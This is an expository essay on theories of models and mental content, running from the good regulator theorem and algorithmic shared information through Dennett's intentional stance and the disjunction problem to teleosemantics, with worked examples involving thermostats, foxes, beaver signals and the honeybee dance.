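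Suppose we pair five people of different ages with five coins, in any way we like, and say that one coin "precedes" another if its partner is older. The coins then have the same structure as the people ordered by age, because we defined the coins' order to match. We could do the same with any other five objects.

The rock is a slightly better case than the coins because its groups of physical conditions really do follow one another in time, whereas the order of the coins is only stipulated. But the rock's groups are themselves stipulated, and that is enough to produce the match. So a common answer to Newman, to admit only real physical relations, isn't sufficient. One also has to restrict which collections of physical conditions count as a single state.

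Thobani requires that someone be able to tell which state the controller is in without looking at the environment. To forecast the waves from the rock, someone has to know whether the rock is in group A. Thobani defined the groups by the waves, so they must either look at the sea or have a list of the clock readings and locations that belong to A. The clock never repeats a state, so the list is endless. The rock would be usable only if the states in a group were similar in some real way, and in general they are not.

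For this particular rock, the groups do have a short rule, if somebody can count the ticks. Group A is an even count on the beach or an odd count on the seabed, and a person who knew that could forecast the waves. The rule is short only because the waves alternate. If the waves followed a complicated rule, placing the thousandth tick in the right group could mean starting from the first wave and applying that rule a thousand times. A person who could do that would already have a model of the waves, and the rock would contribute only a record of the first wave and a count.

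Requiring identifiable states doesn't exclude the spring, since anyone can measure its length with a ruler. Adding the causal requirement excludes both the spring and the complicated version of the rock, but not every trivial case. Suppose someone sets two pendulum clocks in different towns to the same time. Their states match one for one, neither affects the other, and anyone can read either of them. Yet neither clock is a model of the other. According to Thobani, a model also needs an agent that uses the match to guide what it does.

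### Does shared algorithmic information do better?

Ruffini tries to make the old slogan rigorous without assuming linear systems, perfect regulation or known probabilities. His measure is Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million zeros have very low complexity, while the results of a million coin flips almost always need about a million bits. Ruffini treats the world W and the regulator R as programs, and the information that they share is the saving from describing them together:

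M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R).

Ruffini says that a regulator contains a model of the world if M(W:R) is positive, apart from a small margin. He does not require the regulator to copy the world's dynamics.

To measure regulation, he compares the output of the world when the regulator is working with its output when the regulator's signal is set to zero. A thermostat that keeps a room within a narrow band makes the temperature record simpler, and the drop in complexity is Δ. He then assumes that every extra bit of program length halves the prior probability of a program. Given the observed output, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is at most

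C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ),

where C is a constant. If Δ is 20 bits and the pair share nothing, the ceiling is about one in a million, times C. Each shared bit doubles it. Ruffini concludes that a large Δ makes it exponentially unlikely that the regulator and the world share little information.

The ceiling is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, as a radio's mute button shows. An hour of broadcast sound takes millions of bits to describe and an hour of silence takes hardly any, so Δ is enormous, although the button contains no information about the broadcast. Ruffini's ceiling applies to this pair of world and regulator, and it is tiny. But any world that could have produced that sound needs a program about as long as the sound's shortest description, so every candidate pair is improbable, including those with a well-informed regulator.

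The problem appears in the sharper bound that Ruffini gives before simplifying it. That bound has a further factor of 2^(−K(R)), a penalty for the length of the regulator's program. A regulator cannot share more information than it has, so M(W:R) can at best cancel this penalty. A long program derived entirely from the world avoids the penalty, and so does a very short program that shares nothing. Ruffini warns that a simple output alone proves little, since a simple world with a simple regulator would also produce one, and he uses the unregulated run to rule out simple worlds. The radio passes that check because its broadcast is complex.

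Shared algorithmic information could still be a good *definition* of a model, even if good regulation does not guarantee it. It escapes Newman's objection because the length of the program needed to specify a pairing counts too. If the waves follow a long, complicated rule, a rock with an ordinary clock does not shorten the description of that rule, and any scheme for sorting the rock's states to match the waves would itself take a long program.

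Using M(W:R), the information that the world and the regulator share, as the test for a model does not entirely avoid triviality. Two copies of the same novel in different libraries share almost all their information, but neither is a model of the other. M(W:R) is also symmetric, like ordinary mutual information, so by this standard the world contains a model of the regulator whenever the regulator contains a model of the world. And because M(W:R) measures only how much the two have in common, it cannot account for the regulator being wrong about the world.

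## Can a model exist only in an observer's description of the system?

Ruffini, like Conant and Ashby, looked for the model in the regulator itself or in what it shares with the world. Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl, Manuel Baltieri and Matteo Capucci ask instead how an observer can consistently interpret a regulator. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, they prove that an agent can regulate successfully exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that update logically with new information and always imply that its goal is met. "Agent" here includes animals, robots and thermostats.

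### Beliefs as lists of possibilities

In their setup, time moves in steps and nothing is random. At each step, the agent's state determines its action. The environment changes in response and produces a sensor reading, and the agent moves to a new state that depends on its old state and the reading.

An observer chooses a *good set*, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. Because each combination includes both states, the set can define success for a heater that keeps a room warm or an animal that keeps itself warm.

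A *regulating set* is a non-empty set of combinations, all in the good set, such that if the agent and environment are in one of them now, they will be in one of them at the next step. A pair that starts in the regulating set therefore never leaves the good set. Virgo and his co-authors call an agent a good regulator if it has a regulating set.

The *belief map* assigns to each agent state the environment states that occur with it in the regulating set. The observer credits an agent in that state with the belief that the environment is in one of those states. These beliefs specify which environment states are possible, but not how probable they are.

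The lists count as beliefs only if they update properly. Suppose a person knows that the environment is in one of the states on a list, then acts and gets a reading. She can work out where each state would have led, cross out those that would have given a different reading, and keep the rest as her new list. The belief map is *consistent* if the list for the agent's next state always includes everything on hers. It may include more, because an agent can forget details it doesn't need.

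The proof is short because the regulating set and the belief map contain the same information. Suppose the agent and environment can't leave the regulating set. If an environment state is on the list for the agent's present state, that combination is in the regulating set. The next combination is then also in the set, so the next environment state is on the list for the agent's next state. The map is therefore consistent. Conversely, if the lists update consistently, every combination in the set leads to another one in the set.

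The other two properties translate directly. The regulating set has a member if and only if at least one list isn't empty, and all its members are good if and only if every possibility on every list satisfies the goal.

The theorem doesn't need the strong assumptions of earlier results. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, by the same four people, required a controller that fully observed the thing it controlled, but the new theorem applies even when an animal senses only part of its surroundings. It also implies that an organism that successfully regulates only its own body has, in this sense, a model of its environment.

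### A thermostat with two beliefs

Take a thermostat with two states. In "heat" it raises the temperature by 1, and in "cool" it lowers it by 1. It then reads the new temperature and switches to "cool" if the reading is 2 or more, and to "heat" otherwise. The good temperatures are 1 and 2.

| State and temperature now | Next temperature | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| heat, 1 | 2 | cool |
| cool, 2 | 1 | heat |
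| heat, 2 | 3 (too hot) | cool |
| cool, 1 | 0 (too cold) | heat |

The first two rows lead to each other indefinitely, and the other two lead directly out of the good set. So the only regulating set is "heat at 1" and "cool at 2". The belief map assigns the belief {1} to "heat" and {2} to "cool".

We can check that these beliefs update properly, starting with the thermostat in "heat". A person who knew that the temperature was 1 and raised it by 1 would expect a reading of 2 and, after getting it, would believe {2}. The thermostat gets that reading and moves to "cool", whose belief is {2}.

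An observer can't assign beliefs arbitrarily. If we swap them, so that "heat" means {2} and "cool" means {1}, the person would expect heating to bring the temperature to 3, but the thermostat moves to a state that means {1}. If someone wires the thermostat backwards, so that it heats when the room is warm, it has no regulating set for these temperatures, and no assignment of beliefs works.

The observer still has some freedom to choose an interpretation. If all temperatures from 0 to 3 are good, the old regulating set still works, but so does a larger one, in which "heat" means {0, 1, 2} and "cool" means {1, 2, 3}. Both interpretations are valid for the same thermostat, but its beliefs are precise under the first and vague under the second.

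An observer can interpret a system as having beliefs about an environment other than its real one. For example, if a thermostat would also keep a water tank at the right level, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about the tank, even while it hangs on a living-room wall.

The thermostat's beliefs are always true while it stays in its regulating set. If sunshine pushes the room to 6 while the thermostat is in "cool", the belief {2} is false until the room cools to 2 again. But this counts as a mistake because of the regulating set, which the observer chose.

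### The doorstop and the lectern

A doorstop has one state and only holds a door open. By the theorem, it still has a model, because an observer can list all the conditions in which the door stays open and credit the doorstop with the belief that one of them holds. The list might be long and complicated, but the belief never changes. Virgo and co-authors call this interpretation trivial and advise against taking it too seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs about a crime change with each clue and witness, and think that many systems lie in between.

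They describe an interpretation as a stance that an observer can take. The observer chooses the boundary between agent and environment, the agent's goal, and the regulating set, and another observer could choose differently. In their view, the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, but the patterns in the system's behaviour that make the interpretation possible are real.

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways, which he calls stances, to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that the thing works as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour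 we can reliably and extensively predict in this way really has beliefs.

Dennett considers an objection much like the doorstop case. A lectern might believe that it is at the centre of the civilised world and want above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, which is what the lectern does. He rules the lectern out because the intentional stance gives us no new predictive power. We already knew it would do nothing, and we chose the belief and desire to fit.

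The 2025 theorem has no such filter. Its test is whether the beliefs are consistent with the agent's behaviour, and the lectern's are. An earlier paper in the same research programme, *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), explicitly replaced Dennett's comparison of predictions with a check that a system's dynamics are consistent with its being a rational agent. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world.) Consistency can be a very weak requirement. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) find that if we put no limits on an agent's cognition, we may always attribute to it states that combine beliefs with desires and update in a Bayesian way.

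The consistency test does have the advantage that it doesn't depend on how clever the observer is, whereas Dennett's test seems to. An engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, and Dennett imagines Martians who could predict people just as easily from physics. His test may therefore imply that, from the Martians' point of view, people have no beliefs.

Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something objective. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with any of countless finger and vocal movements, and the market responds in the same way to all of them. Someone who sees only the movements doesn't see that they all place the same order. We are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is a matter of fact.

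Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gives a more exact test of whether a pattern is real. Its examples are pictures made of 900 dots each, in which black and white bars alternate with varying amounts of random noise. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every dot, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. By this test the thermostat's pattern is real, because "the temperature alternates between 1 and 2" is much shorter than a record of a thousand readings. But the bars are also a real pattern, and nobody supposes that the picture has beliefs, so a real pattern need not be a pattern of belief.

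### Being a model and having one

Researchers who use the free-energy principle also attribute beliefs to very simple things. They map a system's internal states to probability distributions over the states of the world outside it, and interpret these distributions as the system's beliefs. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) began to develop a theory of when this interpretation is appropriate. The 2025 theorem came partly from an effort to remove technical assumptions from one version of the principle. In that version, a map from internal to external states arises from the system's steady state, much as the belief map arises from a regulating set, though Virgo and his co-authors don't know whether the two results are precisely related.

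Some authors, such as Seth and Tsakiris (2018), distinguish *being* a model from *having* one. A fish whose body suits the water is a model of it, but has a model only if some of its states encode beliefs about the water. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats these as parts of a continuum, on which a simple organism's body may do some of the work that explicit beliefs do in a complex one. It is easy to slip between the two, as Kirchhoff and colleagues do when they argue that a system which acts to reduce its uncertainty "must have a model" of its environment's regularities, then conclude in the next sentence that the organism "will become a model".

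The thermostat seems to have a model, because its two states encode different beliefs. Virgo and his co-authors speak of "having" a model, but admit that their theory could be called one of "being" a model, since the observer supplies the beliefs. The thermostat contributes only two states and a switching rule. The fact that heating raises the temperature by 1 appears only in the observer's description of the room. *From Maps to Metabolism* takes it as given that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature, but "contains" is too strong for a model of this kind.

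Some proponents of the free-energy principle make similarly modest claims. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls the principle "(almost) tautological" and compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which describes how things move but could not be refuted by an experiment. Experiments can, however, refute a specific generative model, which is a set of assumptions about how hidden causes produce a particular system's sensations. *A tale of two densities* holds that the generative model "never actually exists outside the dynamics" of the organism. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* defends a fictionalist account in which we can assign mathematical content to essentially all of a system's internal states, so no special part of the brain holds the representations.

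*How Stress Can Change Our Deepest Preferences* applies the free energy principle to thermostats, viruses and civilisations, noting in brackets that they "look as if they" minimise free energy. If this description fits all of these, learning that it fits a system tells us little about how that system works.

### Does allowing trivial models help?

Virgo and his co-authors allow trivial models to deal with apparent counterexamples to the claim that every good regulator has a model. Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that perform tasks without any obvious model. By the theorem, these agents do have models, though some may be trivial.

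This keeps the general claim true by removing most of its content. The theorem is an equivalence, so saying that an agent has a model adds nothing to saying that it can regulate. Someone who thinks that calling a regulator a model merely redescribes it can accept the whole theorem. Virgo and his co-authors largely concede this. Conant and Ashby had concluded that there was no point in designing a regulator without first building a model, and Virgo and his co-authors decline to draw that conclusion from their own result.

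But the details of a belief map can still be informative. The detective's map would show what she knows at each stage and how evidence changes it, and the thermostat's map shows that it distinguishes two temperatures. So we need a way to say how much a map differs from the doorstop's. Virgo and his co-authors suggest that one might score interpretations numerically, but leave this for later work.

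A simple score would measure how much the agent's state narrows down the environment, beyond what the regulating set already does. In the thermostat's regulating set the temperature is 1 or 2, and the thermostat's state determines which, so it scores one bit. The doorstop scores zero. With the wider range of good temperatures, the vaguer interpretation narrows four temperatures to three and scores about 0.4 bits. The score therefore depends on the interpretation as well as the device.

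Correlation alone can also produce a positive score. Suppose the wind follows a fixed rule and a weathervane always turns to match the wind's direction. If an observer counts every combination of vane and wind directions as good, the combinations in which the two agree form a regulating set. The vane is assigned the beliefs "north" and "south" and scores one bit, although its beliefs don't help achieve any goal.

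*True Believers* suggests a better measure. Dennett points out that a simple thermostat could also control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If we give it eyes to spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest dealer, it would work in fewer and fewer other settings. Eventually, for practical purposes, only one interpretation fits. One could measure a model by how many rival interpretations it excludes, though Dennett gives no way to count them. The doorstop would score low, since it would work equally well against almost any door.

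No one seems to have published a measure designed for belief maps since the theorem appeared. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) applies the theorem and repeats that the model is an external observer's interpretation. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) gives a formal condition for ruling out "non-trivial" agents, but the condition concerns agency and is either met or not, so it doesn't measure degree.

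The nearest thing to a score is Ruffini's shared information, M(W:R), which he proposed without discussing the theorem. A doorstop would score close to zero because it takes very few bits to describe. But no program can compute M(W:R) exactly, so Ruffini recommends estimating the drop in complexity, Δ, by compressing the regulated and unregulated records with ordinary software. That brings back the problem of the mute button. On a windy day, an unsecured door swings unpredictably and a door with a doorstop doesn't move, so the drop would be large. By Ruffini's test, that would be strong evidence that the doorstop contains a model of the wind.

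## Why can information never be false, and why does that matter?

Ruffini's shared information, like ordinary mutual information, doesn't measure whether one thing is wrong about another. In the 1970s and 1980s, several philosophers tried to explain how thoughts can be about things by starting from informational links between events, and they had great trouble explaining how a thought could be mistaken.

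### Spots and bus bells

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished two uses of the verb "mean". Someone who says "Those spots mean measles" can't go on to say that the patient doesn't have measles, because without measles the spots didn't mean measles, whatever the doctor thought. But a passenger who says that three rings on the bell mean the bus is full can consistently add that it isn't full and the conductor has made a mistake. Grice called the first kind of meaning *natural* and the second *nonnatural*.

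Grice explained nonnatural meaning by people's intentions. Roughly, a bus conductor means something by ringing the bell if he intends the rings to produce a belief in the passengers, partly by getting them to recognise that intention. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out, this can't explain how thoughts come to be about things, because an intention already has content. Philosophers who wanted to explain content without presupposing it therefore began with natural signs such as spots and smoke.

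In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske gave an exact definition of natural information, which is what we can learn about one event from another through a lawful or statistical link. An event of type R *indicates* C if and only if the probability of C given R is one, provided that certain background conditions hold. For a doorbell, these "channel conditions" include intact wiring. C need not cause R, since the two may have a common cause, but the link can't be a coincidence.

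In a neighbourhood where only visitors ring doorbells, a ringing bell indicates that someone is at the door. Dretske imagines that people start making doorbells out of nuts, so squirrels begin to ring them. A ring then no longer indicates a visitor, even when a visitor is there, because the probability of a visitor given a ring has dropped below one.

It follows that nothing can indicate falsely. Suppose R occurs and C is not the case. If the channel conditions have failed, R doesn't indicate C. If they hold, then R can occur without C, so the probability of C given R is less than one, and again R doesn't indicate C. (Strictly, an event of probability one can fail to occur, but Dretske said that he meant a lawful regularity that rules out R without C.)

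In *Counterfactuals, Probabilities, and Information* (2008), Cohen and Meskin defend an account that replaces the probability with a conditional. On their account, R carries the information that C if R would not have occurred without C. Information in this sense cannot be false either, because if R has occurred without C, the conditional is false and R does not carry the information that C.

### The cat and the small fox

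Suppose that cats usually cause a certain brain state, R, in an animal. According to the crude causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it, so R represents cats. One evening a small fox causes R. Intuitively, the animal has mistaken a fox for a cat. But according to the theory, R now represents small foxes too, so it means "cat or small fox" and is correct. R can never be wrong on this theory, because anything that causes it becomes part of what it represents.

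Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem* because the theory produces contents joined by "or" where it shouldn't. Jerry Fodor gave it its best-known form in 1984. Dretske's stricter relation has the same problem. Once foxes can set off R, the probability of a cat given R is below one, so R no longer indicates a cat. The probability of a cat *or* a small fox given R may still be one, in which case R indicates a cat or a small fox.

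The problem also arises without mistakes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mick talks about his childhood dog and reminds Scott of his own childhood cat. Scott has made no mistake, but Mick's talk caused his thought, so on the crude theory the thought means something like "cat or talk of pet dogs". We often think about things that are not in front of us, and a theory of content has to allow for that too.

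### Information by degrees

Few signals meet Dretske's standard. Children who ring the bell and run away are enough to stop it from indicating a visitor. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, therefore weakens the requirement. In his account, R carries natural information about C if it changes the probability of C, given the background data. He measures the amount as

log₂ [P(C | R) / P(C)],

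with the background data included in both probabilities. The amount is positive if R makes C more likely and negative if R makes it less likely. Averaged over all combinations of signals and conditions, it is the mutual information.

Animals learn from imperfect signals. Stegmann's *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information* describes experiments in which Robert Rescorla gave rats electric shocks. When a shock followed 40 per cent of tones and never came without one, the rats associated the two as strongly as they could. They learned almost as well when the rate was 20 per cent. But when shocks also came 20 per cent of the time without the tone, the rats hardly learned the association, although the tone and the shock occurred together as often as before. The rats learned the association well only when the tone raised the probability of a shock.

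The weaker account fits these rats, but it increases the surplus of contents. Suppose that cats cause 95 per cent of R's firings and small foxes cause the other 5 per cent. At any moment there is a 10 per cent chance that a cat is in view, a 1 per cent chance that a small fox is, and a 14 per cent chance that a bird is, and no two of them are ever in view together. R fires 8 per cent of the time, always in response to a certain pattern of light on the animal's eye.

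| Condition | Chance before R | Chance given R | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 10% | 95% | 3.25 |
| A small fox | 1% | 5% | 2.32 |
| An animal with whiskers | 11% | 100% | 3.18 |
| A warm body | 25% | 100% | 2.00 |
| The pattern of light | 8% | 100% | 3.64 |

R carries information about everything in the table. It also carries information about birds, whose chance has dropped to zero.

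Probabilities don't identify cats as what R means. If R means whatever is most probable when it fires, whiskers, warm bodies and the pattern of light are all better candidates than cats. If R means whatever it carries the most bits about, the pattern of light is the best candidate. The same problem arises in other cases because the ratio P(C | R)/P(C) equals P(R | C)/P(R), which is highest for any condition C that never occurs without setting off R. The nearest cause usually fits that description better than the cat does.

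Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory (1999) excludes the pattern by considering only natural kinds, such as species. It says that a term in an animal's thought refers to the kind that sets it off most reliably. In the example, R fires for 76 per cent of cats and 40 per cent of small foxes, so R means "cat" and firing for a fox is a real mistake. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. A child with little experience of pigs may think of a pig more reliably on hearing "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than on seeing one. If sentences count as kinds, the child's thought would refer to the question.

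### When the fox sets it off

If information is probabilistic, R can carry information about cats when there is no cat, so the information may seem to be false. Stegmann compares how different versions of probabilistic information treat such a case.

For Nicholas Shea, R carries the information that C obtains if, for some natural reason, C is more likely when R occurs than when it doesn't. He seems to allow each firing to carry whatever information the type carries. When a fox triggers R, R would then carry the false information that a cat is there. But foxes are also more likely when R occurs, so every firing would carry the information that a fox is there. That would be false 95 per cent of the time, exactly when the detector is working well, so falsehood of this kind doesn't show that the detector has made a mistake.

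In her earlier work, Ruth Millikan held that R's firings carry information about cats only if they come about in the usual way. On this view, a firing caused by a fox carries none, so natural information is never false. Stegmann objects that the firing caused by a fox belongs to the same imperfectly correlated type as the others, so correlation can't determine whether it carries information.

Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini, in *Information without truth* (2010), challenge the assumption that information must be true. They argue that an R caused by a fox does carry information about a cat, but only that a cat is *probably* there, which is true given R. So they drop the requirement that C be the case, but R still conveys nothing false. Baker (2021), in *Natural Information, Factivity and Nomicity*, rejects the move to probabilities and defends a lawful kind of information that does require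 C to be the case, so this view doesn't allow a mistake either.

Like the implicit model of Still and colleagues, the information can't go out of date. If foxes multiply until they cause half the firings, R then carries the information that a cat is 50 per cent likely. How much information R carries also depends on where we count cases. R may indicate cats perfectly in a street that foxes never visit, but not in the town as a whole. Millikan later proposed counting only the cases that the animal or its species has encountered. Scarantino likes this proposal but would also include any other evidence the animal has, and he accepts that information then exists only relative to a possible receiver.

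### Do foxes depend on cats?

Fodor's own solution was to ask how the causes of a state depend on one another. A fox sets off R only because it looks like a cat and cats set off R. Cats, on the other hand, would set off R whether or not foxes did. Fodor called this *asymmetric dependence*. R means "cat" if:

1. it is a law that cats cause R;
2. anything else that causes R does so only because cats do, and not the reverse;
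3. this dependence holds at a given time, and isn't just a fact about how the links arose.

To test the second condition, we imagine breaking one link and ask whether the other survives. If cats stopped setting off R, foxes would stop too, but if foxes stopped, cats would still set it off. The theory also handles Scott's case, because talk of a dog can bring a cat to his mind only if cats can do so. The third condition covers Pavlov's dogs, which salivate at a bell only because they first salivated at food. This dependence lies in the past, so the theory doesn't imply that salivation means food.

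The theory has trouble with causes that bypass the senses. Adams and Aizawa objected that an electrode in the right place could cause R even if cats could not. If almost any brain state can be produced this way, almost none satisfies the second condition. Fodor's laws concern an "intact" perceiver, which might exclude the electrode, but then the theory needs an account of what makes a perceiver work properly.

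The pattern of light causes a different problem, because the theory implies that R means the pattern rather than cats. If cats changed their appearance, they would stop setting off R, though the old pattern still would. If the pattern stopped setting off R, cats would stop too. The link between cats and R therefore depends on the link between the pattern and R, and not the reverse. Adding other routes from cats to R, such as the sound of a cat, doesn't make R mean cat. Breaking any one route leaves the others intact, so there may be no single link on which all the rest depend, and in that case R would have no meaning under the theory.

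It is also unclear why the dependence should hold. Explaining it by saying that the animal takes the fox for a cat assumes that R already means "cat". Without that assumption, the case looks symmetrical. Suppose a simple sensor fires at any warm body of a certain size. Changing the sensor would stop it from responding to both cats and foxes. Making cats much larger would stop it from responding to cats but not to foxes, and making foxes much larger would do the opposite. Neither link depends on the other, because both depend on size. Fodor offered his conditions as sufficient for meaning, not as necessary, so the sensor doesn't refute him, but his theory gives us no reason to say that the sensor is ever mistaken.

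### Good conditions for what?

Under an older approach, which Dennis Stampe introduced in 1977, R might mean whatever would set it off in ideal conditions. Similarly, the number of a tree's rings gives its age if the weather has been normal. In good light and at close range, only cats set R off, so R means "cat", and it is false when a fox sets it off at dusk.

Appealing to ideal conditions works only if we can say what makes conditions ideal without first saying what R means. If R's job is to detect cats, dusk is a bad condition because R also responds to foxes. But R works well at dusk if its job is to detect small furry animals, and daylight is worse because R then misses the foxes. So we have to know what R means before we can rank the conditions.

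A theorist could avoid the circle by specifying the conditions as a level of light and a distance in metres. But Fodor asked why the meaning R has in those conditions should carry over to others. R might mean "cat" by day and "cat or fox" at dusk, and then it would never be wrong. Specifying daylight also doesn't settle whether R means the cat or the pattern of light on the eye, because the cat sets off R through that pattern at noon too.

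Dretske looked at the period when the state acquires its meaning. A teacher trains the animal until R responds to cats and not to foxes or stuffed toys, and if anything else sets off R after the training, that response is a mistake. Fodor replied that learning has no clear end. He also pointed out that if a fox had appeared at dusk on the last day of training, it would have set off R, so the animal may just as well have learned "cat or fox at dusk". If we say that it learned "cat" because the teacher meant it to, the explanation relies on the content of the teacher's intentions.

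Even ideal conditions might not guarantee a correct representation. Angela Mendelovici argues that a state could misrepresent reliably, as when it represents things as intrinsically heavy. Nothing has that property, since weight depends on gravity, but the same sorts of objects would set off the state every time. The misrepresentation would explain why someone expects something hard to lift on Earth to be hard to lift on the Moon. A theory that defines content by what causes a state in ideal conditions would count such a state as correct.

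These theories lack a standard that doesn't depend on content. A column of mercury responds to both temperature and air pressure, and its function determines whether it is a thermometer or a pressure gauge. Once it has a function, it can work well or badly. People give the mercury its function, but Dretske later looked to selection and learning for the functions of an animal's states.

The theorems about prediction and regulation have the same problem when their conclusions are about mutual information. The particle in two wells is on the opposite side from its signal one time in ten. When the particle is on the left, its position carries the information that the signal is probably on the left, and that remains true even when the signal is on the right. The mismatch is an error only if the particle ought to match the signal. As with the weathervane mounted backwards, the mutual information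 doesn't settle whether the two ought to match or be opposite. Showing that a system has mutual information with its environment, however much, therefore doesn't show that it has a state that could be mistaken.

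## Can a history of selection give a state a meaning?

Several philosophers have looked to natural selection for a standard that an animal's states can fail to meet. If a mechanism exists today because its states used to match some condition, then its function is to produce states that match that condition, and it can perform that function badly. Philosophers call theories of content built on this idea *teleosemantics*. In *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, Godfrey-Smith (1998) says these theories have an advantage in explaining error and unreliable representation, but are controversial because they make the content of an organism's present thoughts depend on its history.

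### Functions that a thing can fail to perform

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright connected a thing's function with the reason it is there. Hearts are there because they pump, not because they make a sound. A heart has to exist before it can pump, so its own pumping can't explain why it exists, but through natural selection the pumping of earlier hearts can. The philosopher Justin Garson gives the example of zebras, whose stripes deter biting flies. Striped zebras left more offspring than stripeless ones because flies avoided them, which is part of why zebras have stripes now.

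In 1991 Karen Neander defined the function of an organ as whatever organs of that type did for the organism's ancestors that led natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ. She also counted benefits to relatives. A worker bee that stings an intruder has no more offspring as a result, but her mother, the queen, does. Bourrat (2021) points out in *Function, persistence, and selection* that the sting therefore has the function of defending the hive.

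Ruth Millikan calls such a function a *proper function*. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) sketches a two-part definition. A thing has the proper function of doing F if it is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of things that did F, and exists partly because they did. It also has that function if a device whose own function is F made it as the normal means of doing F. The second part covers new things. If an octopus wears a pattern that no octopus has worn before, the pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because the mechanism that produced the pattern has that function.

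On this account, a thing's function comes from its history, so it can have a function it is unable to perform. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, and a defective can opener is still for opening cans. Robert Cummins's rival account doesn't allow for functions that a thing can't perform. For Cummins, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system, so clouds have the function of making rain in the water cycle, but a cloud that drifts off without raining hasn't malfunctioned.

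When we say that a heart is "supposed to" pump, we are therefore only stating a fact about the past. A trait can also lose its function. Penguins' flippers no longer have the function of flight, although their ancestors' forelimbs did, so some philosophers count only recent selection when they assign functions.

### The function of indicating

Under Dretske's strict definition, no state can indicate falsely, so in 1986 he proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. Suppose selection favoured a brain state because it indicated cats to an animal's ancestors. If a fox triggers the state, the state doesn't indicate a cat, but its function is still to indicate cats, so it falsely represents a cat as present. Foxes don't become part of the state's content, because they don't help explain why the state exists.

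The proposal has a difficulty because the strict definition allows no exceptions. If foxes had occasionally set off the state throughout its history, it would never have indicated cats, so selection couldn't have favoured it for indicating them. Dretske could answer that it did indicate cats in good conditions, but he would again have to say which conditions are good.

Dretske worried more about another problem, which he illustrated with a bacterium steered by magnetism. A state that indicates a distant thing also indicates the nearer signal that carries information about it, so selection could have favoured the state for indicating either one. For a time he held that a creature can represent a thing only if it can learn new ways of detecting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this seems to rule out the representations that inborn senses produce, and Dretske later appears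 to have dropped the learning condition as a general requirement.

### Signals between a producer and a consumer

Millikan shifted attention from what a state indicates to the system that uses it. On her theory, a *producer* makes a representation and a *consumer* acts on it, and evolution or learning has fitted the two to each other. The content of the representation is the condition that had to hold for the consumer's ancestors to succeed in the usual way. "Usual" here refers to the successes that explain why consumers of that kind spread, even if most attempts failed.

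A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and the beavers nearby dive. The first beaver is the producer of the signal and the others are its consumers. To find out what the splash means, we ask why diving succeeded on the past occasions when it helped beavers enough for the habit to spread. It succeeded because there was danger near the place and time of the splash. The place and time are part of the signal, so a splash by the dam at dusk means danger by the dam at dusk.

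If a falling branch startles a beaver into splashing, the other beavers dive needlessly and the splash is false. It would be false even if most splashes were false alarms. Suppose that a needless dive uses one unit of energy, that a dive away from a real predator saves fifty, and that nine splashes in ten are false alarms. Over ten splashes, a beaver that always dives ends up 50 − 9 = 41 units ahead of one that never does. Selection can therefore favour the response even though a splash makes danger only 10 per cent likely, which is too low for a splash ever to have indicated danger in Dretske's sense.

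David Papineau makes the same point in *Teleosemantics* about vervet monkeys, which have a special call for eagles. He supposes that clouds and aeroplanes prompt most of these calls. A needless glance at the sky does little harm, but missing an eagle can be fatal. Only the glances that save a monkey from an eagle explain why monkeys respond to the call, so it means "eagle", just as sperm are for fertilising eggs even though most never do.

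Lucky success doesn't make a representation true. Papineau imagines a thirsty monkey that heads for a stream because it believes there is water in it. The stream has dried up, but the monkey comes across a pool halfway there and drinks. The belief is still false, and it hasn't performed its function of fitting the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

Several of Millikan's interpreters hold that only conditions specific to the signal count toward what a beaver's splash means. This excludes gravity and breathable air, which diving requires but which are present whether or not a beaver splashes.

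The honeybee's waggle dance has a richer content. Back at the hive, a forager runs in a straight line while waggling her body. The bees that follow the dance then fly in a direction and for a distance that depend on the direction and duration of the run. Suppose, for simplicity, that the angle between the run and the vertical gives the angle between the flight and the sun, and that each second of running stands for a kilometre. A two-second run at 40 degrees to the right of vertical then means there is nectar two kilometres away, 40 degrees to the right of the sun. Millikan calls such a scheme a *mapping rule*. It gives a content even to a dance that no bee has danced before, and it makes errors measurable. If the dancer is off by ten degrees, the bees that follow her arrive about 350 metres from the flowers.

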